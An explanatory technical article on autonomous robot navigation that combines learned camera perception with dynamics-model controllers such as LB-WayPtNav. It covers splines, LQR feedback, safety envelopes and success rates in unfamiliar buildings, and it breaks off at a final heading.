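# Robot navigation with learned perception and a dynamics model: unseen environments, perception errors and safety envelopes

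## The parts of the loop and three meanings of an unseen environment

Autonomous navigation is the task of getting a robot or vehicle to a goal without a collision or a human operator. Engineers have automated machines for decades in settings they understood well beforehand, such as car assembly lines. *Safe and Data-Efficient Learning for Robotics* (Bansal, 2020) addresses a harder case, in which the robot has no map of the place it enters and has to rely on its own sensors. In many designs for this case, a neural network, which is a program that engineers fit to example data instead of writing its rules by hand, interprets the camera or depth image. A controller then computes the robot's movements using equations for the vehicle's motion.

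In a simple example, a small wheeled robot has to cross an unfamiliar office to a point 11 metres ahead and 5 metres to the left. It has one forward-facing camera and no floor plan. The robot takes an image (sensing). Its perception module, the learned part, turns the image into something the controller can use, such as a map of obstacles or a waypoint, which is an intermediate position and heading to reach next (interpreting). The controller computes a path and the speeds needed to follow it (planning), and the motors carry out the first stretch (acting). The cycle then repeats with a new image from the robot's new position.

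### State, control input and feedback

The state of the robot is the set of numbers that describe it at one moment. For the office robot three numbers are enough: two for its position on the floor and one for its heading. The control input is what the controller can choose, here the forward speed and the turn rate. A dynamics model is a set of equations for how the state changes under a given control input. Its general form is

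z′ = f(z, u, d)

where z is the state, z′ its rate of change, u the control input and d a disturbance. Bansal counts two kinds of thing as disturbance: outside influences, such as wind on a drone, and physical effects that the equations leave out, such as friction between tyres and floor.

No model is exact, so a robot that computed its commands once and then followed them blindly would drift. Control engineers call this open-loop control. Bansal compares it to looking once at a cluttered living room and then crossing it with eyes shut. Even if the plan is perfect, some steps will be slightly too long or too short, and the walker will eventually hit a table. A walker with open eyes notices the error and corrects it. This correction is feedback, and a system that keeps making it runs in a closed loop. A wheeled robot can manage with slower feedback than a helicopter or a two-legged robot.

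For small ground robots a common choice of dynamics model is the Dubins car. Bansal, Tolani and colleagues (2019), in *Combining Optimal Control and Learning for Visual Navigation in Novel Environments*, write it as

x′ = v cos φ

y′ = v sin φ

φ′ = ω

Here x and y are the robot's position, φ is its heading as an angle from the x axis, v is its forward speed and ω is its turn rate. The equation for x gives the part of the speed that carries the robot along the x axis, which is all of it when the robot points along that axis and none of it when the robot points at right angles to it. The equation for y does the same for the y axis. The equation for φ sets the heading's rate of change equal to the commanded turn rate. For example, a robot driving at 0.5 metres per second with a heading of 30 degrees moves about 4.3 centimetres along x and 2.5 centimetres along y in a tenth of a second. The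 equations don't allow the robot to slide sideways, so it has to turn to reach a spot directly beside it.

The limits on v and ω matter as much as the equations. The textbook section *15.3.1 Dubins Curves* fixes the forward speed and sets a minimum turning radius, while Bansal and Tolani's version lets the speed vary between zero and a maximum. *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) gives a worked example in which the speed lies between 0.1 and 1 metre per second and the turn rate is at most 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per second. At full speed, the tightest circle has a radius of 1 metre. The speed never drops to zero, so this car cannot stop in front of a wall and has to turn away in time.

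Stanford ASL's *Mobile Robot Kinematics*, a set of course notes, derives the same three equations from a single wheel that rolls without slipping, and calls them the "unicycle model". The notes class the model as kinematics, which covers restrictions on motion that do not come from forces, and reserve "dynamics" for equations with forces and mass. The navigation papers use "dynamics" for both. The model is a simplification, because a real robot needs time and motor torque to reach a commanded speed, and its wheels can slip. Bajcsy and colleagues allow for such differences with a disturbance of up to 0.1 metres per second along each axis.

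### Three ways to build the robot

The oldest of the three designs builds a geometric map and plans on it. A depth sensor measures distances, and software combines them into a map while estimating the robot's position in it. A planner then looks for a path through the free space. Where the map ends, the robot follows a fixed rule, such as driving to the nearest unexplored region. This design uses no experience from other buildings, such as the fact that a hallway is usually the way to a distant goal. Bansal, Tolani and colleagues add that the maps are poor around transparent or shiny objects, in strong light and on surfaces without texture.

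An end-to-end policy replaces the chain with one network that maps sensor data straight to control commands. It can pick up regularities such as the hallway, but it also has to learn from data how the robot moves, which an engineer could write down in three lines. Training can require a very large amount of data. *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) cites policies trained on billions of simulated frames, the equivalent of 80 years of navigation.

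The design discussed here combines a learned perception module with a model-based controller. In Bansal and Tolani's robot, for example, the network proposes the next waypoint and the controller uses the Dubins car model to get there. The network only has to learn "where to go" because the model's equations determine "how to go".

| Design | Learned from data | Supplied by the engineers | Worked out on the spot |
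|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric map and planner | Nothing, in the pure form | Dynamics model, mapping method, exploration rule | The map and a path through it |
| End-to-end policy | Where to go and how to move | Training examples or a reward; no dynamics model in use | The next command |
| Learned perception with model-based controller | Where to go, or what the image contains | Dynamics model, limits on speed and turn rate | A waypoint or map, then a path |

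The survey *Motion Planning and Control for Mobile Robot Navigation Using Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a single end-to-end network can avoid cascading errors, which occur in robots with separate modules when a fault in the representation of the surroundings passes on to the planner. But the survey also found that end-to-end systems had not been proven reliable in the real world, and a third of those it covered could not take a goal from the user. Separate modules make faults easier to find, which is one reason Microsoft gives for splitting perception from control in its own systems. Engineers can also replace one module and keep the rest, as Gervet and colleagues did when they put a different image-recognition network into their map-based robot.

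The word "modular" covers more than one arrangement. The robot used by Gervet and colleagues moves in fixed steps of 25 centimetres forward or 30 degrees of turn. Its results are therefore evidence about learned perception combined with a map and a planner, but they do not test a controller that computes speeds from a dynamics model.

### Three senses of "unseen"

All these systems aim at "unknown", "novel" or "unseen" environments, and papers use the words for three different things.

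**Space the sensors have not yet observed.** The far side of a desk is unseen in this sense, even in a building the robot has crossed many times. *Visibility-Aware RRT∗ for Safety-Critical Navigation of Perception-Limited Robots in Unknown Environments* (2024) separates the known collision-free space, which grows as measurements accumulate, from the unmeasured space. A planner can treat unmeasured space as free, or it can keep the robot inside the known collision-free space. Bajcsy and colleagues treat everything unsensed as an obstacle. This can make the robot very cautious at the start, when it has sensed little, but they accept that in exchange for safety against unexpected obstacles. *UNSEEN* (2026) cuts each planned path at the boundary of known space. *SCOPE* (2026) has the robot choose its movements partly for the views they provide, because a camera with a narrow field of view may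 otherwise never make the observations needed to certify the way ahead.

An unseen environment can be **a new place of the same kind**, such as another office for a network trained in offices. Bansal, Tolani and colleagues trained on scans of two buildings and tested on a third. All three contained offices and labs, but their layouts and looks were quite different. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) makes the idea precise by assuming that the training environments and the new one are independent draws from the same probability distribution. The method doesn't need an explicit description of this distribution, only a set of examples from it. It bounds the average cost of a control policy over new environments. For a ground robot that avoids obstacles using a depth sensor, training in 1,000 simulated environments gives a guaranteed expected collision-free rate of 87.9%. This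 figure is an average over environments, so the robot could still collide every time in one particular room.

**A place of a different kind.** If the robot leaves the office for a warehouse or a greenhouse, the new place no longer comes from the distribution behind the training data. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a network learned from and the data it receives in use. It can occur even when two places look the same to a person. Gervet and colleagues scanned a real home, rebuilt it in simulation, and ran the same end-to-end policies in both versions. One policy, trained in simulation with the actual robot's camera settings, found its target object in 7 of 10 attempts in the simulated copy and in none of 10 in the real home. The rooms and furniture were the same, but in their analysis the images differed most.

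The same team's main result for end-to-end learning is a fall in success from 77% in simulation to 23% across six real homes. This overstates the loss somewhat, because the 77% belongs to the variant that did best in simulation. The variant tested in the homes had scored 48% in simulation, so its success rate roughly halved. The modular robot's success rate rose from 81% to 90%. Gervet and colleagues say this is because the part that decides where to explore uses a top-down map with labelled objects and never handles raw images, so it is much less exposed to changes in how those images look.

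A guarantee for one of these senses does not carry over to the others, because each rests on a different assumption. The rule of staying out of unsensed space holds in any kind of building, but only if the space that the sensors report as free is actually free. Bajcsy and colleagues explicitly make this assumption, taking perception to be perfect within the sensor's range. If the depth camera does not detect a glass partition in the unfamiliar office, the map will show the floor behind it as free and the rule will permit the robot to drive there. Such a failure is plausible, since Gervet and colleagues traced most of their modular robot's remaining errors to the depth sensor, including reflections in mirrors and television screens.

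Majumdar's bound on the average over new offices accounts for such misreadings if glass partitions are as common in the training environments as in the new ones. But it gives no assurance for this partition on this run, and it no longer holds if the next building is of a different kind. Majumdar and colleagues need a separate extension of their method for test environments from another distribution. A good result in a different kind of place proves little about other places, because environments can differ in countless ways and a test covers only a few of them.

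### What the controller takes on trust

Feedback corrects the gap between the robot's actual and planned positions, so it deals well with a slipping wheel or a slightly wrong speed, but it does not correct a misread image. If the plan runs through the glass, accurate feedback brings the robot to the glass more reliably. A wrong movement also changes what the camera sees next, which can make another error more likely. The safety question for the whole design is therefore how much a controller can guarantee when its decisions are only as good as the perception output they depend on. Bansal similarly notes that a safety analysis is only as accurate as its dynamics model. Perception errors depend on the building, whereas an engineer can at least measure the dynamics model's errors on the robot before it enters.

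The usual protection is a safety envelope, which consists of a safe set and a safety filter. The safe set contains all the states from which the controller can still avoid every collision under any allowed disturbance. The safety filter lets the planner act freely inside this set and overrides the planner at the edge, so that a bad choice cannot take the robot into a state where a collision is unavoidable. Bajcsy and colleagues tested an envelope on a real robot whose planner used a learned network and a single colour camera. The envelope steered the robot clear of a chair that the planner alone had driven into. It had its own information about where the obstacles were, and the proof of safety depends on that information being correct.

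## From camera image to motion: one system step by step

Bansal and Tolani's robot system is called Learning-Based WayPoint Navigation, or LB-WayPtNav. The robot follows a smooth path towards each waypoint for H seconds before it takes a new image. Bansal and colleagues used H = 1.5 for most of their work.

The example below follows the office robot through a single cycle. The goal is 11 metres ahead and 5 metres to the left, and the robot is driving straight ahead at 0.4 metres per second. *Generating Robust Supervision for Learning-Based Visual Navigation Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Li, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) gives limits that match the TurtleBot 2, the small wheeled robot in both projects. It can drive at up to 0.6 metres per second, turn at up to 1.1 radians (63 degrees) per second and accelerate at up to 0.4 metres per second squared. The waypoint, the duration of the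 path and the controller's weights are illustrative.

### From the image to a waypoint

The image is 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, or about 150,000 numbers in total. The network receives these and four more: the two coordinates of the goal relative to the robot (11 and 5), the forward speed (0.4) and the turn rate (0). It outputs three numbers, which give the waypoint's distance ahead, its distance to the left and the heading the robot should have on arrival.

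Most of the network is a ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network with 50 layers. The layers pass small filters across the image, and each layer combines the patterns from the previous one into larger patterns. Bansal and colleagues started from a version already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They replaced the top layer, which names the object in the picture, with five layers of 128 units each. The goal position and the two speeds enter just before these five layers, so the layers combine the image content with the place the robot has to reach.

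For this reason, the same view can lead to different waypoints. In one test, the robot started twice from the same spot, and the waypoints led through the doorway when the goal was in a nearby room and down the hallway when it was in a room further away. Bansal and colleagues also blanked out rectangular patches of the image and measured how far the waypoint moved. It moved furthest when the patches covered walls, doorways, hallways or obstacles such as rubbish bins. When they blanked out a wall, the waypoint shifted to the shorter path that would have been open without it. These are individual examples, but they suggest that the network responds to the objects that matter for the route.

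A waypoint can lie out of sight. In another test, a door hid the place the robot had to reach next, but part of a second hallway was visible, and the network put the waypoint in that hallway. This saves the robot a lot of exploring. But the network predicts waypoints from experience, so it may put one where no sensor has confirmed that the floor is free.

Suppose the office robot's image shows a desk straight ahead and open floor to the left of it. The network outputs a waypoint 1.6 metres ahead and 0.8 metres to the left, with a heading of 37 degrees to the left. Many systems instead use the direction of the straight line from the robot to the waypoint as the heading, which would be 27 degrees here. Bansal and colleagues show a case where the path with the straight-line heading hits an obstacle, while another heading takes the robot around it to the same point.

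### A path the robot can drive

The planner now needs a path that starts with the robot's present position, heading and speed and ends at the waypoint. It uses a spline, which is a curve made of polynomial pieces. LB-WayPtNav uses third-order polynomials, one for each coordinate. For the coordinate x, with t as the time since the start, the polynomial is

x(t) = at³ + bt² + ct + d

It has four unknown coefficients, so four conditions are enough to determine it. As Toussaint (2024) explains in his notes on splines, these can be the position and the speed at the start and at the end. If the path lasts τ seconds, begins at x₀ with speed v₀ and ends at x₁ with speed v₁, the coefficients are

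d = x₀

c = v₀

b = [3(x₁ − x₀) − τ(v₁ + 2v₀)] / τ²

a = [−2(x₁ − x₀) + τ(v₁ + v₀)] / τ³

(Toussaint's notes give the first term of a with the opposite sign, which makes the curve miss its end point.) The cubic curve has the smallest total squared acceleration of all the curves that meet the four conditions, so it is a gentle path for a real robot. The computer only has to solve a few linear equations to find it.

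Let the example path last 4 seconds and end at a speed of 0.5 metres per second. At a heading of 37 degrees, that speed has a part of 0.4 along x and a part of 0.3 along y. The formulas then give

x(t) = 0.4t

y(t) = 0.075t² − 0.00625t³

The robot always points along the curve, so the two polynomials also determine its speed and turn rate.

| Time (s) | Ahead (m) | Left (m) | Heading (degrees) | Speed (m/s) | Turn rate (rad/s) |
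|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 25 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.51 | 35 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 37 | 0.50 | 0 |

All the values stay within the TurtleBot's limits. The turn rate jumps from 0 to 0.38 radians per second at the start, which the Dubins car model allows because the turn rate is one of its control inputs.

Some waypoints fail this test. If the same path had to take 2 seconds, the robot would need to average at least 0.89 metres per second, well above its maximum. Bansal and colleagues give another example, in which a robot already rolling forward cannot reach a waypoint that consists of a turn on the spot. They point out that many learned systems ignore such limits and choose from a fixed list of moves, which often makes a real robot drive in a jerky, stop-and-go way.

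### Keeping the robot on the path

LB-WayPtNav supplies the feedback with a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard method for correcting deviations. The lecture notes *Trajectory stabilization and neigboring extremals* describe how LQR works for a planned path. It deals only with the deviation, which is the difference between the actual and the planned state. While the deviation is small, a linear model describes its changes well enough, even though the vehicle's equations are nonlinear. The engineer chooses weights for the squared deviations and squared corrections, and the regulator is the rule that minimizes their weighted sum.

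The rule has a simple form, which DFKI Underactuated Lab's *Time Varying Linear Quadrativ Regulator (TVLQR)* writes with a minus sign:

u = u* − K(z − z*)

Here u* is the planned speed and turn rate, z* is the planned state and z is the actual state. K is a set of gains, numbers that determine how strongly to correct each kind of deviation. Bansal and colleagues write the rule with a plus sign, so their K includes the minus sign.

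Suppose that the wheels slip and the office robot is 10 centimetres behind its planned position. To keep the arithmetic short, let the controller make three corrections, half a second apart. Each correction is an extra speed s, and it reduces the lag by 0.5s. The weights are 1 for the squared lag and 0.25 for the squared extra speed, so a lag of 10 centimetres costs as much as an extra 20 centimetres per second. Poonawala Lab's *Finite Horizon LQR* gives the general procedure, which starts at the last step and works backwards. With these numbers it becomes

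K = 0.5P′ / (0.25 + 0.25P′)

P = 1 + P′(1 − 0.5K)

P is the remaining penalty per unit of squared lag, and P′ is its value one step later. At the last step, P′ is 1. Working backwards from there gives a gain of 1 for the last step, 1.2 for the middle one and 1.23 for the first. The robot therefore first adds 1.23 × 0.10, or about 0.12 metres per second, and drives at 0.52 instead of 0.40. Its lag shrinks from 10 centimetres to 3.8, then 1.5 and finally 0.8. A higher weight on the extra speed would make the robot catch up more slowly.

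Sideways errors are harder to correct, since the robot has to steer back to its path. On a straight path at 0.4 metres per second, one reasonable choice of weights gives an extra turn rate of 5 times the sideways offset (in metres) minus 2 times the angle (in radians) at which the robot points towards the path. A robot that is parallel to its path but 4 centimetres to the right of it then turns left at 0.2 radians per second. When the offset has shrunk to about 2.6 centimetres, the robot points nearly 4 degrees towards the path and the extra turn rate is zero. The robot then straightens out as the offset shrinks further.

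The gains depend on the model, the planned path and the weights, but not on how far the robot strays from the path, so the computer can calculate them all as soon as it has the spline. The Dubins car equations leave out mass and inertia, but the TurtleBot still stayed within 4 centimetres of its planned path in a real hallway full of parked bicycles, which is good evidence for this half of the system.

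After 1.5 seconds the robot has moved 60 centimetres forward and 15 to the left, and has turned 25 degrees to the left. It discards the remaining 2.5 seconds of the path. The software recalculates the goal's position relative to the robot, now 11.5 metres ahead and 9 centimetres to the left, and the network receives a new image. Between the two images, the robot in this example travels 62 centimetres without any camera information reaching the controller. At full speed it would travel 90.

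### How the network learns to place waypoints

The network needs examples of good waypoints, and Bansal and colleagues produced 125,000 of them without human labelling. They took scans of two buildings for which they had complete maps, picked random pairs of start and goal positions, and had a program they call the expert solve each task using the map.

The expert uses model predictive control, in which it plans ahead, carries out only the first part of the plan and then plans again. Each time, it tries many waypoints on the floor within the camera's field of view. It computes a spline to each waypoint and rules out those that break the limits on speed and turn rate. For the rest, it adds up a cost over the first 6 seconds in steps of 0.05 seconds. It chooses the waypoint with the lowest total cost, drives towards it for 1.5 seconds and repeats the process until it reaches the goal. Each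 repetition yields one training example containing the image from that position, the relative goal, the two speeds and the chosen waypoint.

The cost at each step is

J = (max{0, λ₁ − d_obs})³ + λ₂(d_goal)²

In the first term, d_obs is the distance to the nearest obstacle. Bansal and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.3 metres, so an obstacle further away than that adds nothing. At 0.2 metres the term is 0.001, and at 0.1 metres it is 0.008. In the second term, d_goal is the length of the shortest collision-free route to the goal, and the weight λ₂ sets the balance between the two terms.

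If the goal is behind a wall, minimizing straight-line distance would drive the robot up to the wall, while minimizing route length takes it to the door. The expert gets the route length from the map. To reproduce the expert's waypoint from the image alone, the network has to learn what doorways and hallways look like and where they tend to lead.

According to Bansal and colleagues, the obstacle term weighs more heavily than the goal term because it is cubic and the goal term is only quadratic. With distances in metres, this is true only if λ₂ is small, since the cube of a number below 1 is smaller than its square. For example, shortening a remaining route of 10 metres by 10 centimetres lowers the goal term by about 2λ₂, while passing a desk at 20 centimetres instead of 10 lowers the obstacle term by 0.007. The expert therefore prefers the wider berth to the shorter route only if λ₂ is below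 about 0.0035. The formula does not rule out collisions, so the expert's paths stay clear of obstacles only through the balance between the terms.

The expert has an exact map and could pass a desk at a distance of 2 centimetres, but it keeps 30 centimetres of clearance to allow for the network's errors. Bansal and colleagues found that accurate waypoints were much harder to learn when the expert's paths ran close to obstacles, and that the robot then collided far more often. If the network places a waypoint 10 centimetres too close to a desk, the robot hits the desk when the expert's path passes it at 5 centimetres, but clears it by 20 centimetres when the path passes at 30. Training does not prevent such errors, because it minimises the mean squared error of the waypoint, which counts an error of 10 centimetres towards the desk the same as one of 10 centimetres away from it.

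Li and colleagues report that the margin around obstacles in the original expert makes narrow openings impossible to enter, so the network gets no demonstrations of how to pass through them. Their version of the expert instead takes the network's prediction error into account when it computes the waypoints.

Training ran for 35,000 rounds with 64 examples each, so the network went through each example about 18 times. With that much repetition, a network can fit the two buildings too closely. Bansal and colleagues therefore randomly blurred the images, deleted pixels, replaced small regions with uniform patches, and changed the brightness, contrast, saturation and sharpness. They also varied the camera's field of view and its tilt, since a real camera tips slightly as the robot drives. These distortions raised the success rate in the unfamiliar third building from 48% to 81%.

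Every image in this training set comes from a position on the expert's path, so the network gets no practice in recovering from positions that only a mistake would lead to. *Combining optimal control and learning for autonomous aerial navigation* (Lin, Huo and Hu, 2021) describes a student project that adapted LB-WayPtNav to a simulated drone. During data collection, the drone mostly followed the expert's waypoints at first and increasingly followed the network's over time, while the expert still supplied the correct answer for each image. Its training set therefore also included views from positions that the network's own errors led to.

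### What the system takes for granted

LB-WayPtNav relies on exact knowledge of the robot's own state. The simulator provides this, but the real TurtleBot estimates its position from on-board odometry, which drifts over longer distances. The software uses this estimate to compute the relative position of the goal, and the LQR uses it to compare the actual state with the planned one. A heading error of 3 degrees, for example, shifts a goal 12 metres away by more than 60 centimetres, and Bansal and colleagues only count a run as successful if the robot gets within 30 centimetres of the goal. Feedback cannot correct this error, because the controller uses the same wrong estimate to calculate how far the robot is from the planned path.

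The second assumption is that **the surroundings do not move**. Neither the waypoint nor the spline accounts for an obstacle's motion. Frequent new images can partly compensate for this. Bansal and colleagues shortened H to 0.5 seconds and repeatedly moved a chair into the robot's way, and the robot still reached its target without a collision. This was a single additional experiment with one obstacle, and a person walking briskly towards the robot would be a harder test.

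The network also has no memory. It computes each waypoint from the current image alone, so anything that has left the camera's view no longer affects the waypoint. Bansal and colleagues report that the robot typically gets stuck when it is too close to an obstacle or would have to go back the way it came. Lin and colleagues saw the same two failures in their drone. The lack of memory may also explain a result from Li and colleagues, who varied how often the robot computed a new waypoint. The success rate rose as the frequency increased to four times per second, but dropped sharply at between six and seven. They attribute this to short-sighted decisions, since a robot that cannot remember earlier views gains less from looking more often.

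The planner's only information about obstacles is the waypoint itself, which is the most important gap for safety. It can test whether the drone can reach a waypoint within its speed limits, but not whether a desk stands in between. In the example above, the planner would have computed the same spline if the open floor to the left had been a glass table. Lin and colleagues added one simple check, which moves any waypoint outside the camera's view back into it before the planner computes a path. This stops the drone from flying into space the camera has not covered, but it does not help when the network misreads an obstacle in full view.

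### Other outputs and what the controller can check

A waypoint already contains the decision about where to go. Other perception modules output something closer to a measurement and leave that decision to the planner. This affects which errors the controller might catch. For example, *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compresses each camera image into a few numbers that describe the robot's state. The paper also tests the method on data from a small racing car, where the network estimates the car's position from a laser scanner. Two other examples are RTAB-Map, a mapping program that Bansal and colleagues used for comparison, and a race car by Drews and colleagues, which Bansal and colleagues cite as related work.

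| Output | Example | Typical error | What the controller can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | LB-WayPtNav | A point too close to an obstacle or behind it | Whether the robot can get there within its limits |
| Position estimate | Laser-scanner network of Leeman and colleagues | A constant offset, a slow drift or a sudden jump | Whether the change fits the robot's own commands |
| Occupancy map | RTAB-Map | Missing objects | Whether a path crosses an occupied cell |
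| Cost map | Race car of Drews and colleagues | A low cost in a dangerous place | Very little |
| Learned compact state | VISION-SLS | A mismatch that grows where the view is poor | Whether the numbers fit the expected state |

A **position estimate** is the easiest of these to check, because the dynamics model predicts it. A TurtleBot at full speed moves 3 centimetres in 0.05 seconds, so an estimate that jumps by half a metre in that time must be wrong. But a drift of a few millimetres per step passes the same test and adds up over a long run. The robot also can use its position to avoid obstacles only if it has a map that shows where they are. In the racing test, the network had to turn 64 distance readings into the car's two coordinates and its heading.

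An **occupancy map** divides the floor into small cells and marks each one as free, occupied or unknown. Its advantage over a waypoint is that the planner can check every path against it before the robot moves. But this check can miss collisions if the map is wrong. RTAB-Map, which is not a learned system, builds its map from a depth camera. In the tests by Bansal and colleagues, the camera failed to register shiny bicycle frames and helmets, black tyres, monitor screens, thin chair legs and power strips on the floor. The robot collided with some of these objects while following paths that were free according to the map. Further images helped little, because a black tyre, for example, reflects poorly in every image.

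Some perception modules instead output a list of **obstacle boxes**, each with a position and a size. The planner can check a path against the boxes in the same way. The main weakness is also similar, since an object the network misses has no box. A box where there is no object is less dangerous, because it usually only causes a detour or an unnecessary stop.

The output can be even smaller. Leeman and colleagues trained a network to predict only the distance to the nearest obstacle, and combined it with an existing control method as a baseline for their own. The baseline did considerably worse. They attribute this mainly to the control method, which had trouble finding safe actions for a car with nonlinear dynamics, so the result doesn't prove that distance is a bad output. They add that the control method makes no allowance for errors in the predicted distance.

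A **cost map** assigns each place a number for how undesirable it is to drive there, and the planner looks for the path with the lowest total. In the race car of Drews and colleagues, a network learns to produce a cost map from the images of a single camera, and model predictive control drives the car. Cost maps work well for things that are hard to express as free or occupied, such as rough ground. But a cost is not a physical quantity, so the controller has no measurement to compare it with. Because the planner looks for the lowest total, it will also tend to steer the robot toward a spot if the network wrongly assigns it a low cost.

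A **learned compact state** is the least familiar of these outputs. VISION-SLS passes the image through DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, and a second, smaller network reduces the result to a few numbers. Leeman and colleagues train the smaller network so that these numbers match a simple linear function of the robot's state. The training also rewards numbers from which the state can be worked out over several time steps, because a summary that keeps only what is visually striking may be useless for control.

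They then measure the remaining error by comparing the network's output for images taken at known positions with the linear function's value for the true state. They fit a position-dependent upper bound to these errors. In one simulated car park with an overhead camera, they placed an almost opaque patch over the middle of the scene. The bound was larger under the patch, and the planner chose a route around it. With each reading, the controller also receives an estimate of how far off the reading may be, and it stays farther from obstacles where that estimate is larger. Of the other systems in the table, only the laser-scanner network has such a bound, which Leeman and colleagues calibrated in the same way.

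The bound comes from measured examples, so it can fail between them. With 50 calibration images it covered the true error at 91% of the test positions, and with 500 it covered 99%. Leeman and colleagues say it is most reliable near the conditions of the calibration data. For a new environment they recommend measuring the errors again, which takes few images but requires someone to record the robot's true position there. VISION-SLS also needs the obstacles to be specified in advance, because it uses the camera only to determine the robot's state. It therefore solves a different problem from LB-WayPtNav, which can enter a building without a map but gives the controller no indication of how wrong a waypoint might be.

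## How such systems perform in places they were not trained in

Bansal and colleagues tested LB-WayPtNav in 2019, first in one simulated building and then on a TurtleBot in two real ones. The training data included none of these buildings, but it did include similar rooms, hallways and furniture. Much larger navigation networks have appeared since, so the results are no longer representative of what the field can do. They are still useful because the tests compared all three designs on the same tasks.

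### The 2019 tests

The simulated test had 185 tasks (the published percentages fit 186 better). In a typical task, the robot had to get around an obstacle, leave a room or move from one hallway to another. The end-to-end policy learned from the same expert paths as LB-WayPtNav, but its network output speeds and turn rates instead of a waypoint. Two other robots used no learning. They built an occupancy map from perfect depth images supplied by the simulator and planned splines on it. One kept everything it had seen in its map, and the other used only the current image.

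| Robot | Input | Success in simulation | Success on the TurtleBot | 95% range for the TurtleBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LB-WayPtNav | Colour image | 80.65% | 95% (19 of 20) | 75% to 99.9% |
| End-to-end policy | Colour image | 58.06% | 50% (10 of 20) | 27% to 73% |
| Map from the current image | Depth image | 86.56% | 0% (0 of 20) | 0% to 17% |
| Map with memory | Depth images | 97.85% | 40% (8 of 20) | 19% to 64% |

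In simulation, the robot with the full map nearly matched the expert, which solved every task. Bansal and colleagues expected this because mapping programs assume perfect depth, which the robot had. The robot that mapped only the current image is the fairer comparison, since LB-WayPtNav has no memory either. That robot solved only 11 more tasks than LB-WayPtNav, although it had exact distances and LB-WayPtNav had only a colour image.

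The ranking reversed on the TurtleBot. Each robot attempted each of four tasks five times, in settings that included a hallway narrowed by a rack of bicycles, an open area with chairs and sofas, a room with one way out, and an area with sunlight coming through the windows. The depth camera missed the shiny, black and thin objects described above, and the robot with the full map ran into some of them on the first two tasks. In the sunlit area, the light corrupted its map. The robot without memory tended to drive too close to obstacles and never recovered. LB-WayPtNav uses colour images, in which a black tyre is easy to see. Its training images also included many changes of brightness and contrast, which Bansal and colleagues credit for its good performance in the sunlight.

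The reversal reflects one particular depth camera as much as the use of maps. In tests by Gervet and colleagues in six real homes, a robot with a map, a fixed exploration rule and a different depth camera found its target in 80% of 60 attempts. They also scored collisions more leniently, failing a run only after more than 20, while Bansal and colleagues counted a single collision as a failure.

A rate from 20 runs is imprecise. The 95% range in the table contains the true success rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. For 19 successes, its lower end is the rate p at which a series of 20 runs would produce 19 or more successes only 2.5% of the time:

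p²⁰ + 20p¹⁹(1 − p) = 0.025

The solution is p = 0.75, so the result is compatible with a robot that fails on one run in four. LB-WayPtNav's range still lies just above that of the end-to-end policy, so its lead is fairly secure. But 10 successes against 8 is too small a difference to show whether the end-to-end policy performs better than the full map. The calculation also treats all 20 runs as independent. Five runs on one route are more alike than runs in five different offices would be, so the uncertainty about the next office is larger than the table shows. The simulated rates are accurate to within about 7 percentage points for that one building.

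### What the division of labour contributes

LB-WayPtNav and the end-to-end policy learned from the same paths and received the same kind of images, so the gap between them comes mainly from the model-based controller. An end-to-end network has to get the speed and turn rate right at every moment, and in a narrow hallway a small error can cause a collision. Even on the simulated tasks that every robot completed, the end-to-end policy took 19.2 seconds on average, compared with 11.5 for LB-WayPtNav, and its jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was about 20 times as high. When Bansal and colleagues penalised jerk during training, the movement became smoother but the success rate dropped significantly.

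In LB-WayPtNav, the planner handles these details instead of the network, and the feedback controller corrects deviations from the planned path. The end-to-end network outputs commands directly, so there is no planned path to correct towards.

Bansal and colleagues report that LB-WayPtNav fails to predict good waypoints when objects look too different from those in its simulated training images, and they suggest further training on real images. The other main failures happen when the robot starts too close to an obstacle or has to turn back. These have more to do with the system's lack of memory, so they would probably also occur in a familiar building.

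### Drones and moving people

Lin and colleagues directly measured how much a simulated drone's success rate dropped in an unfamiliar place. The drone's waypoints include a height, so it can fly over a table or under an overhang. They collected 20,000 training examples in each of four scanned indoor scenes. The drone succeeded in 93% of its flights in those scenes and in 76% of 200 flights in a fifth scene. The test included no rival method and no real flights, and one new scene is not enough to establish whether the 17-point drop is typical.

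People are harder to avoid than furniture because the robot has to allow for where they will be in a few seconds. In *Visual Navigation Among Humans With Optimal Control as a Supervisor*, Tolani, Bansal and colleagues (2020) kept the waypoint network and the planner but changed the training. They placed 6,000 realistic synthetic figures in scanned office buildings and simulated a person walking near the robot. They also added a third term to the expert's cost function, which penalises closeness to the person at each future moment. The expert is given the person's path, so its waypoints avoid it. The network receives only one image and has to infer the person's motion from cues such as the distance between the legs and the direction of the toes.

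During training, the expert took the person into account only when the person was visible in the current image. Without this rule, the success rate fell from 81% to 68%, because the network had to imitate detours around someone it could not see.

The simulated test used 150 tasks (though the percentages reported here fit 154) in a new building with new human figures. The retrained robot succeeded in 80.52% of them, the original LB-WayPtNav in 67.53% and an end-to-end policy in 52.60%. A planner with perfect depth that treated the person as a stationary object succeeded in 76.63%. Another planner, which had the person's exact position and heading and avoided everywhere the person might go, succeeded in 94.81%, but its success rate fell by 7 percentage points when Tolani and colleagues added errors to the position and heading.

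Tolani and colleagues then ran four encounters with real people, five times each, in two new buildings. In one, a person walking past suddenly turned towards the robot. The retrained robot succeeded in all 20 runs, the original in 3 and a robot with a depth map in 7. The original had succeeded in 19 of 20 runs among stationary objects, so its high success rate in new buildings was a poor guide to how it would handle new situations there. The encounters were chosen to require anticipation, so 3 in 20 is not the original's general success rate in buildings with people. With only 20 runs, even the retrained robot's perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of up to 17%. In simulation, it collided when it had to cross the paths of two people walking in opposite directions. It can also react too late to someone who approaches from outside the camera's view, which was only about 50 degrees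 wide on the real robot.

### Models trained on data from many robots

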